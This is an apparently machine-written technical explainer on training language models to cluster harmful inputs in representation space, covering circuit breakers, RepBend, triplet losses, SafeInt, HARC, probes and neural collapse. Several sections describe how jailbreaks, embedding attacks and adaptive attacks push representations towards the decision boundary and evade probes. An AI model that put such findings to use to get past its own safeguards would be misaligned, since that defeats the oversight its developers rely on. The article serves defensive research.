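# Clustering harmful inputs in representation space: a robust or a brittle safety strategy?

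## What does it mean to cluster harmful inputs, and what would count as robust?

Safety training teaches large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and the like. But people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. One family of defences works on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt, instead of on the wording of the prompt or the answer. Developers train the model, or a detector attached to it, so that harmful inputs produce internal states that are close together and far from those of ordinary inputs. Any input whose state falls into the harmful group then triggers a refusal or an alarm. Researchers disagree about how well this holds up, partly because they use "robust" to mean different things when they test it.

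### Representations, compactness and separation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers, 32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B, then updates each list using context from other tokens. An input's *representation* is the list of numbers the network holds at a given layer while processing that input. Researchers often use the list at the prompt's last token, because by then the network has processed the whole text. In Llama 3 8B this list has 4,096 numbers, so each input is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

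Positions in that space seem to carry meaning. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), describes the field's working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode high-level concepts, such as truthfulness, as directions in the space. The survey finds much stronger support for the claim that some concepts are encoded this way than for the claim that all are.

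Two common measures for comparing representations are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), depends only on direction. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) are about 2.2 units apart, but their cosine similarity is 1.

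Suppose a network represents each input with only two numbers. Two harmful requests land at (6, 1) and (6, 3), and two benign ones at (1, 6) and (3, 6). The harmful pair is centred at (6, 2) and the benign pair at (2, 6). *Compactness* is how close the representations of one class lie to each other. In this example, every point is 1 unit from its own centre. *Separation* is how far the representations of one class lie from those of another, and the two centres are 5.7 units apart. Cosine similarity is also higher between the two harmful requests (0.96) than between the two centres (0.60). A simple detector could assign each new input to the class with the nearer centre, which puts the decision boundary on the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal.

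Real models show this pattern to very different degrees. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar format and length. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the two directions in which the representations varied most captured 50.43% of the total variation, and 85.57% of that was between the two classes. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore accounted for at least 43% of the total variation. In Google's Gemma 7B the share was 8%. Neither model had been trained to form clusters. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to safety training, which they describe as explicit in Llama 2 and absent in Gemma.

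Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) can also weaken the separation. In *Q-realign* (2026), the benign and malicious groups became harder to tell apart after fine-tuning, and harmful output rose sharply. And the size of the gap depends on which benign prompts are used to measure it. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a signal, based on how a model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer, that told harmful prompts from routine requests quite well. It did worse when the harmless prompts touched on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. A reported separation score therefore depends on both the model and the two datasets used to measure it.

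### Changing the model, or only reading it

Some developers use clustering to change the model itself. The best-known example is circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their training makes the representations behind harmful answers orthogonal to their original directions and keeps benign representations where they were. When the altered model starts on a harmful answer, its text becomes incoherent or turns into a refusal. This scatters the harmful representations, so it is not strictly clustering. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* and added terms to the training objective that pull harmful representations towards a common centre and keep benign ones away from it.

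Other developers leave the model unchanged and attach a probe, a small classifier that detects harmful inputs from the model's representations. Running a probe takes little compute because the model has to produce those representations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed probes that now run on the public Gemini service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, uses a probe as the first stage of a larger filter. Probes of this kind don't create clusters, so they can only use whatever separation the model already has.

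A detector can also do its own clustering. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained a separate small text encoder to group harmful inputs together and benign inputs together. They summarised each class by a handful of centres, or prototypes, and compared a new input's cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype with its distance to the nearest benign one. The clustering step raised the detector's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points across four test collections. This is decent evidence that clustering helps in the easy case, where inputs resemble the training data.

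The two approaches fail in different ways. An operator can quickly adjust a detector's threshold, but if the detector misses a prompt, the model is as likely to answer as it would be without the detector. An altered model needs no second system, and anyone who downloads the weights also gets the defence. But if it misclassifies a harmless request as harmful, the user may get gibberish.

### The hope, and two doubts

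Clustering is attractive because it might cover attacks that nobody has listed. People can phrase a request for a dangerous recipe in many ways, in any language, in code or inside a story. If all of these phrasings lead to the same region of representation space, a defence that acts on that region doesn't need a list of them. Zou and colleagues call their method "attack-agnostic" because they expect the states that produce a harmful answer to be the same whatever the prompt. Simko and colleagues likewise expect a concept to stay in the same place in the space when the format changes.

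Models that were not trained to cluster harmful inputs provide some support for this. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined representations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered lay close to harmful prompts that it refused. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, prompts were grouped by whether the model refused them, so the answered harmful prompts lay with the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. So some jailbreaks succeed even though the model still represents the request as harmful, and a defence that reads the right position could catch them.

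New attacks may land outside the harmful cluster. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an unfamiliar kind of harmful request produces the point (−3, −2). It is 9.8 units from the harmful centre and 9.4 from the benign one, so the nearest-centre detector classifies it as benign, although it resembles neither group. The detector would do the same even if each cluster were shrunk to a single point at its centre. Compactness describes only the inputs the developers had, not the rest of the space.

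The other doubt is that attackers may deliberately search for the boundary between the clusters. Lin and colleagues measured where jailbreak prompts lay on the line joining the harmful and harmless centres. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the original harmful requests lay 85.0 units from the harmless centre and 5.5 from the harmful one. For one widely used automated attack, failed attempts averaged 72.6 and 17.8, while successful ones averaged 45.5 and 45.0, almost exactly halfway. That attack was designed only to produce a compliant answer and used no information about the clusters. An attacker who knows about them can aim at the boundary directly. These distances don't measure how much the wording has to change, since a wide gap between representations need not mean a wide gap between texts.

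These doubts correspond to two kinds of test. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the inputs a system trained on and those it later receives, and it can occur without an attacker. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe on expert-written requests for help with cyberattacks and on two sets of disguised versions. The probe missed 8.58% of the plain requests, 2.41% of those in well-known jailbreak formats, and 42.46% of those that another model had newly rewritten. They call the last set "adaptive red teaming", but the rewriting model got no feedback from the probe, so the 42.46% is better read as the effect of a distribution shift. An attacker who could see how the probe responded might evade it more often.

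A standard remedy for both problems is adversarial training, in which developers generate inputs or internal states that make the model fail, then train it on them with the correct labels. Simko and colleagues use it to produce hard negatives, which here are harmful representations that closely resemble benign ones, because training on plain harmful requests mostly reinforces refusals the model already makes.

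### What the attacker can reach

Claims of robustness mean little unless they specify the attacker's access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. Someone using a hosted chatbot can usually only send prompts and read the answers. Some services also reveal the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, which an attacker can use to judge whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, can observe every internal state, and can calculate how a small change to the input would change any of those states. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

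An attacker who holds the weights can also mount an *embedding attack*, which leaves the words unchanged and adjusts the vectors that encode them, including to values that correspond to no word. This threat is realistic for an open-weight model. Zou and colleagues call it "an unrealistically strong threat model", which is correct for a hosted service, where users can only type. In either case, the attack is a useful stress test of the geometry because it shows whether harmful answers remain reachable when the attacker isn't limited to inputs made of words.

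Tests also differ in how much the attacker knows about the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to weights or gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, so two papers can both report "adaptive" tests that involve attackers of quite different strength.

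### Attack success rates and their judges

The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. With thousands of answers to grade, researchers hand the grading to another language model, the judge, and the choice of judge can swamp everything else. Simko and colleagues ran an embedding attack with 41 harmful requests against two versions of their defence:

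| Defence on Llama 3 8B | ASR, HarmBench judge | ASR, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet training | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| Triplet training with adversarial training | 75.61% | 4.88% |

The attack on the second version worked for 31 of 41 requests according to one judge and for 2 according to the other. The judges also disagree about which version is better. Simko and colleagues suspect that the HarmBench judge bases its verdict on the opening words of an answer and counts it as harmful even if the rest is nonsense. This matters because defences that break up a model's representations are meant to produce nonsense. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. The figures above count a request as lost if any of six attack settings worked, while a single setting succeeded against the second version about 24% of the time on average, according to the HarmBench judge.

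*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of several automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their false positives accounted for part of the measured success of many attacks, especially those that generate many answers and keep the one that looks most harmful. People labelled only answers that an automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the audit is good evidence that published attack success rates (ASRs) are too high, but weak evidence about harmful answers that judges miss. A probe's miss rate differs from an ASR because the model may still refuse a prompt that the probe let through.

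### Evidence for "robust" and for "brittle"

A low ASR on a fixed list of old jailbreaks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, though the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. One reliable attack is enough to show that a defence is brittle at a given level of access, but failed attacks are evidence of robustness only in proportion to the skill and effort behind them.

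By that standard, Cunningham and colleagues offer strong evidence of its kind. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking their system, and nobody found one jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. But the result covers only people typing prompts against a probe combined with a separate classifier, so we can't tell from it how much of the protection came from the geometry of representations. Measuring that would require comparing defences that differ only in whether their training includes the clustering terms.

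The location of a successful attack's representation also helps show what failed. If it lies among the benign representations, the attacker has crossed the boundary, and if it lies far from both groups, the training data was too narrow. It can also lie well inside the harmful region while the model answers anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. In that case the model clustered the input correctly but this didn't trigger a refusal, which is probably the easiest of these faults to fix.

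The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, but most real traffic is far from the boundary between harmless and harmful. Kramár and colleagues' probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of legitimate cybersecurity questions that superficially resemble attacks.

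## How is a language model trained to cluster harmful inputs?

Developers fine-tune the model by changing its weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what they want. In ordinary safety training the loss depends on the words the model produces, while in a representation-shaping defence it depends on where the model's representations lie. The main versions of this loss keep benign representations roughly where they were and move harmful ones. They differ in where they move the harmful ones, and not all produce a cluster.

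### Two copies of the model, two sets of texts

Training uses two copies of the model. One is frozen and provides the original representations. The other is trained, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices alongside the original weights without changing them. Both copies process the same texts, and the loss compares their representations. In the formulas below, *b* and *b′* are the representations of a benign text in the original and altered models, and *h* and *h′* are those of a harmful text.

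The training texts are mostly prompts with answers attached. Simko and colleagues label such a pair as harmful if it breaks the developer's rules and the answer is correct and informative. The loss therefore acts on the model's states both while it reads the request and while it writes a harmful answer. A plain harmful request may never lead to the states that occur during a harmful answer, because a safety-trained model refuses it. Zou and colleagues addressed this by deleting the harmful request from training conversations and keeping the harmful answer. For Llama 3, they also added examples of refusals to the benign set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

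### Circuit breakers: away from the old direction

The circuit-breaker loss has a push term for harmful texts and a hold term for benign ones:

push = max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*))

hold = |*b* − *b′*|

The push term is 1 before training, when *h′* and *h* are the same, and falls to 0 when the new representation is perpendicular to the old one. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the term at 0 if the angle between them grows past 90 degrees. The hold term is the Euclidean distance between a benign text's old and new representations, so it is 0 only if the representation has not moved.

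At step *t* of a run with *T* steps, the total is:

loss = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × push + α(*t*/2*T*) × hold

Here α sets the overall strength. For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps, so the weight on the push term falls from 10 to 5 while the weight on the hold term rises from 0 to 5. Training focuses at first on disrupting the harmful representations and then increasingly on keeping the benign ones intact. They applied the push at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU. Other models may need more steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 500 after early experiments suggested that the original schedule was too short.

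This loss can reach its minimum without clustering the harmful inputs, as the two-dimensional example from the previous section shows. The harmful requests were at (6, 1) and (6, 3), and the benign ones at (1, 6) and (3, 6). Suppose training moves the harmful points to (−1, 6) and (3, −6) and leaves the benign points where they were. Each harmful point is now exactly perpendicular to its old position, since 6 × (−1) + 1 × 6 = 0 and 6 × 3 + 3 × (−6) = 0. Both terms of the loss are therefore 0, the best possible value. But the harmful points are neither compact nor well separated from the benign ones, since they are now 12.6 units apart and one of them is only 2 units from the benign point (1, 6).

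Such a collision is much less likely in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A harmful representation that turns away from its old direction will probably also point in a different direction from most benign ones. Any such separation is a by-product, though, because the loss has no term comparing a harmful text with a benign one, or two harmful texts with each other.

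Zou and colleagues also tried losses that move harmful representations towards a target. One pulled them all towards a single random vector, an idea from RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. That would have produced a cluster, but the training failed to converge. Drawing a new random vector at each step worked if all its entries were positive but failed if the vectors were centred on zero. Vectors with only positive entries point in broadly similar directions, so the version that worked probably did some clustering too. Zou and colleagues preferred the cosine loss because it was more stable and gave the best balance between robustness and preserved ability. They mentioned a refusal direction as another possible target but left it to future work.

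Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the push term doesn't directly control how long the new representations become. Zou and colleagues found that they often became much longer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes the harmful representations as thrown off the data manifold, the region where representations of normal text lie. This is consistent with the incoherent text that a circuit-broken model tends to produce, since its later layers receive inputs unlike those they learned to process.

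### RepBend: distance instead of angle, and a shared direction

RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, measures the push as a distance and adds a term that draws harmful representations together:

loss = ½|*b′* − *b*| − α|*h′* − *h*| − β*S* + γ*D*

The coefficients α, β and γ set the weight of each term, and Yousefpour and colleagues used 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The term |*b′* − *b*| again holds benign representations in place. The term |*h′* − *h*| measures how far a harmful representation has moved, and training increases it because it has a minus sign. *S* is the average cosine similarity between all pairs in a set of new representations of harmful prompts, and training increases it too.

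*D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the altered model's predictions on benign text differ from the original model's. If the original model gives each possible next token a probability *p* and the altered model gives it *q*, then *D* is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. It is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities. If the original model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the altered one gives them 90% and 10%, *D* is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms). The hold term keeps the internal states close to the original, and *D* does the same for the predictions that users see.

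The set behind *S* contains harmful prompts followed by harmful answers and also harmful prompts followed by refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues include the refusals among the texts that the hold term keeps in place. The easiest way to raise *S* is therefore to turn the harmful answers towards the refusals, and Yousefpour and colleagues do describe the target as a single "refusal-like" direction. Simko and colleagues relate this term to a pull towards a common mean. For *n* vectors of length 1 with mean μ, the average pairwise similarity is:

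*S* = (*n*|μ|² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The mean of unit vectors has a length close to 1 only if nearly all of them point the same way, so raising *S* gathers the harmful representations around one direction. Their lengths can still differ widely, so RepBend can leave them far apart in Euclidean distance even when they point the same way.

The distance term is also unbounded. With α = 0.5, moving a harmful representation from 10 to 1,000 units away from its original position lowers the loss by 495. Moving it another 1,000 units lowers the loss by a further 500, so the incentive to increase the distance never weakens. *S* lies between −1 and 1, so with β = 0.1 it can change the loss by at most 0.2. The terms for benign text counteract the distance term only if moving harmful representations also disturbs benign text. If training can keep increasing the distance without doing that, the loss decreases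 without limit, as Simko and colleagues point out.

Developers therefore have to decide when to stop training. Yousefpour and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for 300 steps and Llama 3 8B for 450, after searching over run lengths, learning rates and coefficients. They acknowledge that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to these choices, especially the coefficients. The final distance between old and new harmful representations depends partly on the chosen run length, so it is a poor measure of how well the method has worked.

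RepBend's loss has no term that separates harmful from benign representations. Yet when Yousefpour and colleagues compared 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in Llama 3 8B before and after training, the average distance between the two groups had grown, most clearly in the later layers. Some of this growth may reflect longer vectors, since the loss rewards distance from the starting point. The growth also doesn't imply that the prompts form two neat clusters. In a two-dimensional projection of the last layer, the original model showed a harmful and a harmless region, and Yousefpour and colleagues describe RepBend as breaking up this pattern.

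### The triplet defence: four properties in one loss

Simko and colleagues began with a list of what the altered representations should look like:

1. A benign text's new representation should be similar to its old one (*b′* ≈ *b*), so that the model still behaves normally.
2. A harmful text's new representation should differ from its old one (*h′* ≉ *h*), because the old region may still lead to harmful answers.
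3. New benign and new harmful representations should differ from each other (*b′* ≉ *h′*), so that the model can tell the classes apart.
4. New harmful representations should resemble each other (*h′*ᵢ ≈ *h′*ⱼ for two harmful texts *i* and *j*), so that the model gives a uniform reply such as a refusal.

The last property is needed because a model can give a detailed answer only if its internal state preserves the details of the request. If requests for two different poisons produce exactly the same state, later layers cannot give each its own recipe. Clustering in this sense aims to remove information, which is a stronger goal than making harmful requests easy to recognise.

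To get all four properties, Simko and colleagues use a triplet loss, which comes from metric learning and became well known through face recognition. It compares an anchor *a* with a positive example *p* that should be near it and a negative example *n* that should be further away:

triplet loss = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*)

Here *d* measures distance and *m* is the margin. The loss is 0 once the negative is at least *m* further from the anchor than the positive is. In face recognition, the anchor and the positive are two photographs of the same person, and the negative is a photograph of someone else.

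For a harmful text, the anchor is its new representation. The positive is *c*, the average of the new harmful representations in the current batch, and the negative is the text's own old representation:

harmful term = max(0, *d*(*h′*, *c*) − *d*(*h′*, *h*) + *m*ₕ)

For a benign text, the positive is its own old representation and the negative is the harmful average:

benign term = max(0, *d*(*b′*, *b*) − *d*(*b′*, *c*) + *m*_b)

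The margins *m*ₕ and *m*_b can differ. The harmful term provides the second and fourth properties, and the benign term provides the first and third. The complete loss averages each term over the batch and adds the KL divergence *D* on benign text:

loss = α × (average benign term) + β × (average harmful term) + γ*D*

Simko and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, and trained for 1,100 steps with 16 texts per batch. They took harmful representations from layers 20 to 31, the last twelve layers of Llama 3 8B. The centre *c* is a new average for each batch, so the cluster forms wherever the harmful representations gather, not at a point chosen in advance. Simko and colleagues suggest that other targets deserve study.

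#### The harmful term by hand

Take the harmful points (6, 1) and (6, 3) again, use Euclidean distance and set *m*ₕ = 5. Suppose that partway through training they have moved to (6, −3) and (8, −3), so their average *c* is (7, −3). The point that began at (6, 1) is now 1 unit from *c* and 4 units from its old position:

max(0, 1 − 4 + 5) = 2

The margin is not met, so training keeps moving the point. Later the two points reach (6, −7) and (8, −7), with *c* at (7, −7). The same point is still 1 unit from the centre but is now 8 units from its old position:

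max(0, 1 − 8 + 5) = max(0, −2) = 0

The margin is met, so this point no longer contributes to the triplet loss. Moving it another thousand units away would lower RepBend's loss but not the triplet loss.

To satisfy the harmful term, the points must move far enough from their original positions as well as cluster together. If both points merged at (6, 2), halfway between their original positions, each would be 0 units from the centre and 1 unit from its old position. The loss would be max(0, 0 − 1 + 5) = 4, which is higher than the loss for the looser pair partway through training.

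The benign term prevents the collision that circuit breakers allow. Let *m*_b = 3 and suppose the benign point (1, 6) has not moved. The harmful centre at (7, −7) is 14.3 units from this point, so the benign term is 0. If the harmful points had gathered around (2, 4), their centre would be 2.2 units from the benign point and the benign term would be 0 − 2.2 + 3 = 0.8. Training could lower that by moving the harmful centre or the benign point, though moving the benign point would preserve the representation of benign text less well.

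#### What a loss of zero guarantees

With Euclidean distance, these margins imply minimum distances from the harmful centre. Going from *h′* to *h* through *c* can't be shorter than going directly, so *d*(*h′*, *h*) ≤ *d*(*h′*, *c*) + *d*(*c*, *h*). When the harmful term is 0, *d*(*h′*, *h*) is also at least *d*(*h′*, *c*) + *m*ₕ. Therefore *d*(*c*, *h*) ≥ *m*ₕ, which means the new harmful centre is at least *m*ₕ from the old position of every harmful text in the batch. When the benign term is 0, each benign representation is at least *m*_b from the harmful centre.

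Simko and colleagues set *m*ₕ to 1,500 and *m*_b to 500. They combine Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so that both length and direction count. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so with margins this large the Euclidean part probably makes up nearly all of the combined distance, and the gaps above should hold approximately.

This training does not guarantee that the harmful group is tight or that all its members are far from benign text. The harmful term limits a difference between two distances and sets no maximum radius. In the toy example, a harmful point 10 units from the centre has a loss of 0 as long as it is at least 15 units from its old position. The benign margin applies only to the centre of the harmful group. A benign representation 600 units from the centre satisfies it, and a harmful one could lie at the same point without any penalty.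 Training also lowers an average, so a few texts can violate a margin while most satisfy it. Only measurement can show whether the harmful group is tight and whether it has stray members near benign text.

#### The older losses as special cases

Simko and colleagues show that the circuit breaker loss and the RepBend loss, leaving out RepBend's KL term, can both be written as triplet losses with some terms removed. The harmful term in circuit breakers keeps only the cosine distance from the old representation, with a margin of 1. It has no pull towards a centre and no push between benign text and that centre. RepBend keeps a pull towards a centre, measured by cosine, but its margin is in effect infinite. No distance can satisfy that margin, which is why RepBend's distances can diverge.

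The rewriting also makes a controlled comparison possible. Simko and colleagues trained one version without the pull towards the harmful centre or the push between benign text and that centre, and another that lacked only the push. Comparing the full defence with these versions is a better test of clustering than comparing it with published circuit-breaker models, which also differ in data and training length.

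### Hard negatives from an attack module

Plain harmful requests seldom produce the states that lead to harmful answers, so Simko and colleagues' second version generates such states during training, a technique called adversarial hard negative mining.

During training, a small linear module sits between two layers of the model. It alters the internal states that pass through it and is trained to make harmful answers more likely. The defence treats the altered states as further harmful examples and trains the model to move them into the harmful cluster. Training alternates between the module and the defence, so the module keeps adapting as the model changes. Every 30 steps, a new module replaces the old one at a randomly chosen layer between 0 and 20. Of the harmful examples, 70% are ordinary representations and 30% are produced with the module. After training, users run the altered model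 without the module.

This is adversarial training on the model's internal states, without a search for prompts that produce them. It takes less compute than generating jailbreaks for every batch, although the full procedure still took up to 12 hours on one GPU for Llama 3 8B. It may also cover states that no known jailbreak produces. But some of these states may not correspond to any possible text, so part of the training may defend against attacks that no one could carry out by typing a prompt.

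Hard negatives should resemble benign representations, but Simko and colleagues train the module only to elicit harmful answers, and the loss does not reward that resemblance. The module may still produce some resemblance, because a state from which the model complies plausibly looks more benign than one from which it refuses. The module is also linear and acts at one layer at a time, which limits how it can change the states. An attack that changes them in other ways could still produce harmful representations that the defence has not learned to move.

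### SafeInt: moving jailbreaks towards requests the model refuses

The methods above move the representations of harmful inputs out of the region they originally occupied, whereas *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moves jailbreaks into part of that region. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier at every layer of four chat models to tell apart safe prompts, plainly harmful prompts and jailbreaks. From the 10th or 11th layer onwards, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate on jailbreaks of the type used in training. Wu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because their representations differ from those of the plainly harmful requests that the model has learned to refuse. If so, moving a jailbreak's representation into the plainly harmful group should trigger the refusal that the model has already learned.

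SafeInt leaves the model's weights unchanged. It edits the representation of the prompt's last token at layer 12 each time the model runs:

new *h* = *h* + *U*ᵀ(*Wh* + *v* − *Uh*)

Here *h* is the representation of any prompt, harmful or not. The rows of the matrix *U* are a few perpendicular vectors of length 1, and *Uh* gives the position of *h* along their directions. The matrix *W* and the vector *v* are learned, and *Wh* + *v* gives the position *h* should have instead. *U*ᵀ, the transpose of *U*, turns the difference between the two positions back into a full-size vector. The edit therefore changes *h* only along those few directions. If *Wh* + *v* equals *Uh*, nothing changes, which is what should happen on an ordinary prompt. Because the size of the edit depends on *h*, SafeInt needs no separate step to decide whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

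Wu and colleagues train the edit with three losses:

- The classification loss is the average of −log *P* over jailbreaks plus the same average over plainly harmful prompts, where *P* is the probability that a classifier assigns to "plainly harmful" after the edit. It is low when the classifier is confident that both kinds belong to the plainly harmful group.
- The contrastive loss pulls an edited jailbreak towards plainly harmful representations and away from safe ones and from unedited jailbreaks.
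- The reconstruction loss is the average squared change in the representations of safe and plainly harmful prompts. It holds both groups in place.

The contrastive loss divides similarities by a "temperature" of 0.1 before comparing them, which exaggerates small differences. Suppose an edited jailbreak has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a plainly harmful prompt and 0.6 with a safe one. The loss is −log(e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁶)), or about 0.05. If the two similarities were equal, it would be 0.69. The loss doesn't reach 0 at any margin, but widening the gap between the similarities soon lowers it only slightly.

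Wu and colleagues add up the classification and contrastive losses over chosen later layers. They used layer 15 through the last for Vicuna 7B, a chat model with weaker safety training, and only the last layer for Llama 2. The training brings jailbreaks into the group of plainly harmful requests, which ordinary safety training had already formed. It doesn't make that group any tighter, since the reconstruction loss keeps its members where they were. The method therefore depends on how reliably the model refuses requests in that group.

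The triplet defence appears to conflict with this, because it moves harmful representations away from where they were. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the training texts. Simko and colleagues' harmful texts include informative harmful answers, so their old representations are those of a model that is complying. SafeInt's plainly harmful prompts have no answers, and the model tends to refuse them. Both methods are meant to move representations away from states that lead to compliance.

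### Which geometry each method produces

These losses are still in use. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) retrained circuit breakers, RepBend and both versions of the triplet defence on six model families as baselines for a newer method. The table compares what each loss directly rewards, but training may also give a model other properties.

| Method | Where harmful representations go | Draws them together? | Separates them from benign ones? | When the push ends |
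|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Any direction at least 90° from the old one | No | No | At a cosine of 0 |
| RepBend | Far from the old position, towards a shared direction | Yes, by angle | No | When developers stop training |
| Triplet defence | Towards the batch average, away from the old position | Yes | Yes, from the harmful average | When the margin is met |
| SafeInt | Jailbreaks move towards plainly harmful prompts | Yes, jailbreaks only | Yes | Fades gradually |

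Two methods from 2026 also give harmful representations a specific target. In one, *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) first train the model so that the pattern of similarities among harmful prompts differs from the pattern in a second, frozen model. They note that this determines what the representations should be far from but not where they should lie. The same is true of circuit breakers. They therefore add a term that rewards high cosine similarity with a refusal direction, which they calculate before training from examples of refusal and compliance.

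Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, build on the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. For a harmful prompt, their loss is:

max(0, *m* − *p*₁) + max(0, *m* − *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the prompt's representation at the end of the user's instruction, *p*₂ is the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the representation just after the instruction, and *m* is a margin. The loss is 0 when both similarities reach *m*, and a similar loss for harmless prompts penalises any positive similarity. The method applies the same idea to the opening of the model's answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds of jailbreak had each activated only one of the directions before training. After training, both moved into the region of plainly harmful prompts.

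HARC defines a region by two measurements and does not constrain the thousands of other dimensions, so harmful representations can differ widely in those dimensions and still have a loss of 0. This is a much weaker requirement than drawing them towards a single point, and it preserves more of the differences between harmful requests. It may be enough if the aim is to trigger a refusal, since the model only needs to recognise the request as harmful. Pulling the whole representation towards one point makes more sense if the aim is to prevent a detailed answer even when the refusal fails.

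### Only the harmful class gets smaller

None of these methods is designed to gather benign representations into a cluster. Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet defence penalise moving benign representations from their original positions, SafeInt penalises changes to the representations of safe prompts, and AnchorRep and HARC limit changes to the model's predictions on benign text. Benign requests need different representations because a model has to answer a question about Roman history differently from one about a broken dishwasher. It can treat harmful requests alike because a refusal is an adequate response to nearly all of them.

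Training produces, at best, a compact harmful group and leaves the benign class about as spread out as before. It also directly holds in place only the representations of benign texts in the training set. Simko and colleagues took their benign texts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations about subjects such as art, history and technology. A harmless question about poisons is closer in subject to the harmful examples, and little in that set would stop training from moving its representation along with theirs. *X-Boundary* (2025) therefore adds an explicit term to separate harmful representations from safe ones near the boundary.

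A separate detector, such as the one Qiu and Li built, can compress both classes because it only has to output a label. Even if its encoder mapped questions about Roman history and dishwasher repair to the same point, the chatbot it protects could still answer both.

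## What does neural collapse say about tight clusters?

Image classifiers form tight clusters even though their training loss has no clustering term. When developers keep training a classifier that already labels every training image correctly, each class's representations shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out evenly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) named this neural collapse and reported that it came with better resistance to attack. Other researchers have since attacked collapsed networks and tested them on classes absent from their training, which provides direct evidence of how much protection very tight clusters give.

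### Four properties of a collapsed network

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with the same number of images in every class. They studied the last layer before the output, where the network holds a representation *h* of the image. The network scores each class *c* as *w*_c·*h* + *b*_c, where *w*_c is a vector of weights and *b*_c is a single number. It then labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

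Let *C* be the number of classes, μ_c the mean representation of the training images in class *c*, and μ_G the mean over all training images. Late in training, the networks approached four properties:

- NC1, variability collapse: *h* − μ_c → 0 for every training image in class *c*. Each class shrinks to its mean.
- NC2, even spacing: the lengths |μ_c − μ_G| become equal, and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_d − μ_G) → −1/(*C* − 1) for every pair of classes *c* and *d*.
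- NC3, self-duality: *w*_c/|*w*_c| → (μ_c − μ_G)/|μ_c − μ_G|. The weight vector for a class points the same way as its centred mean, which is the class mean minus the overall mean.
- NC4, nearest-centre decisions: the class with the highest score is the class with the smallest |*h* − μ_c|.

A fully collapsed network therefore behaves like the nearest-centre detector in the first section.

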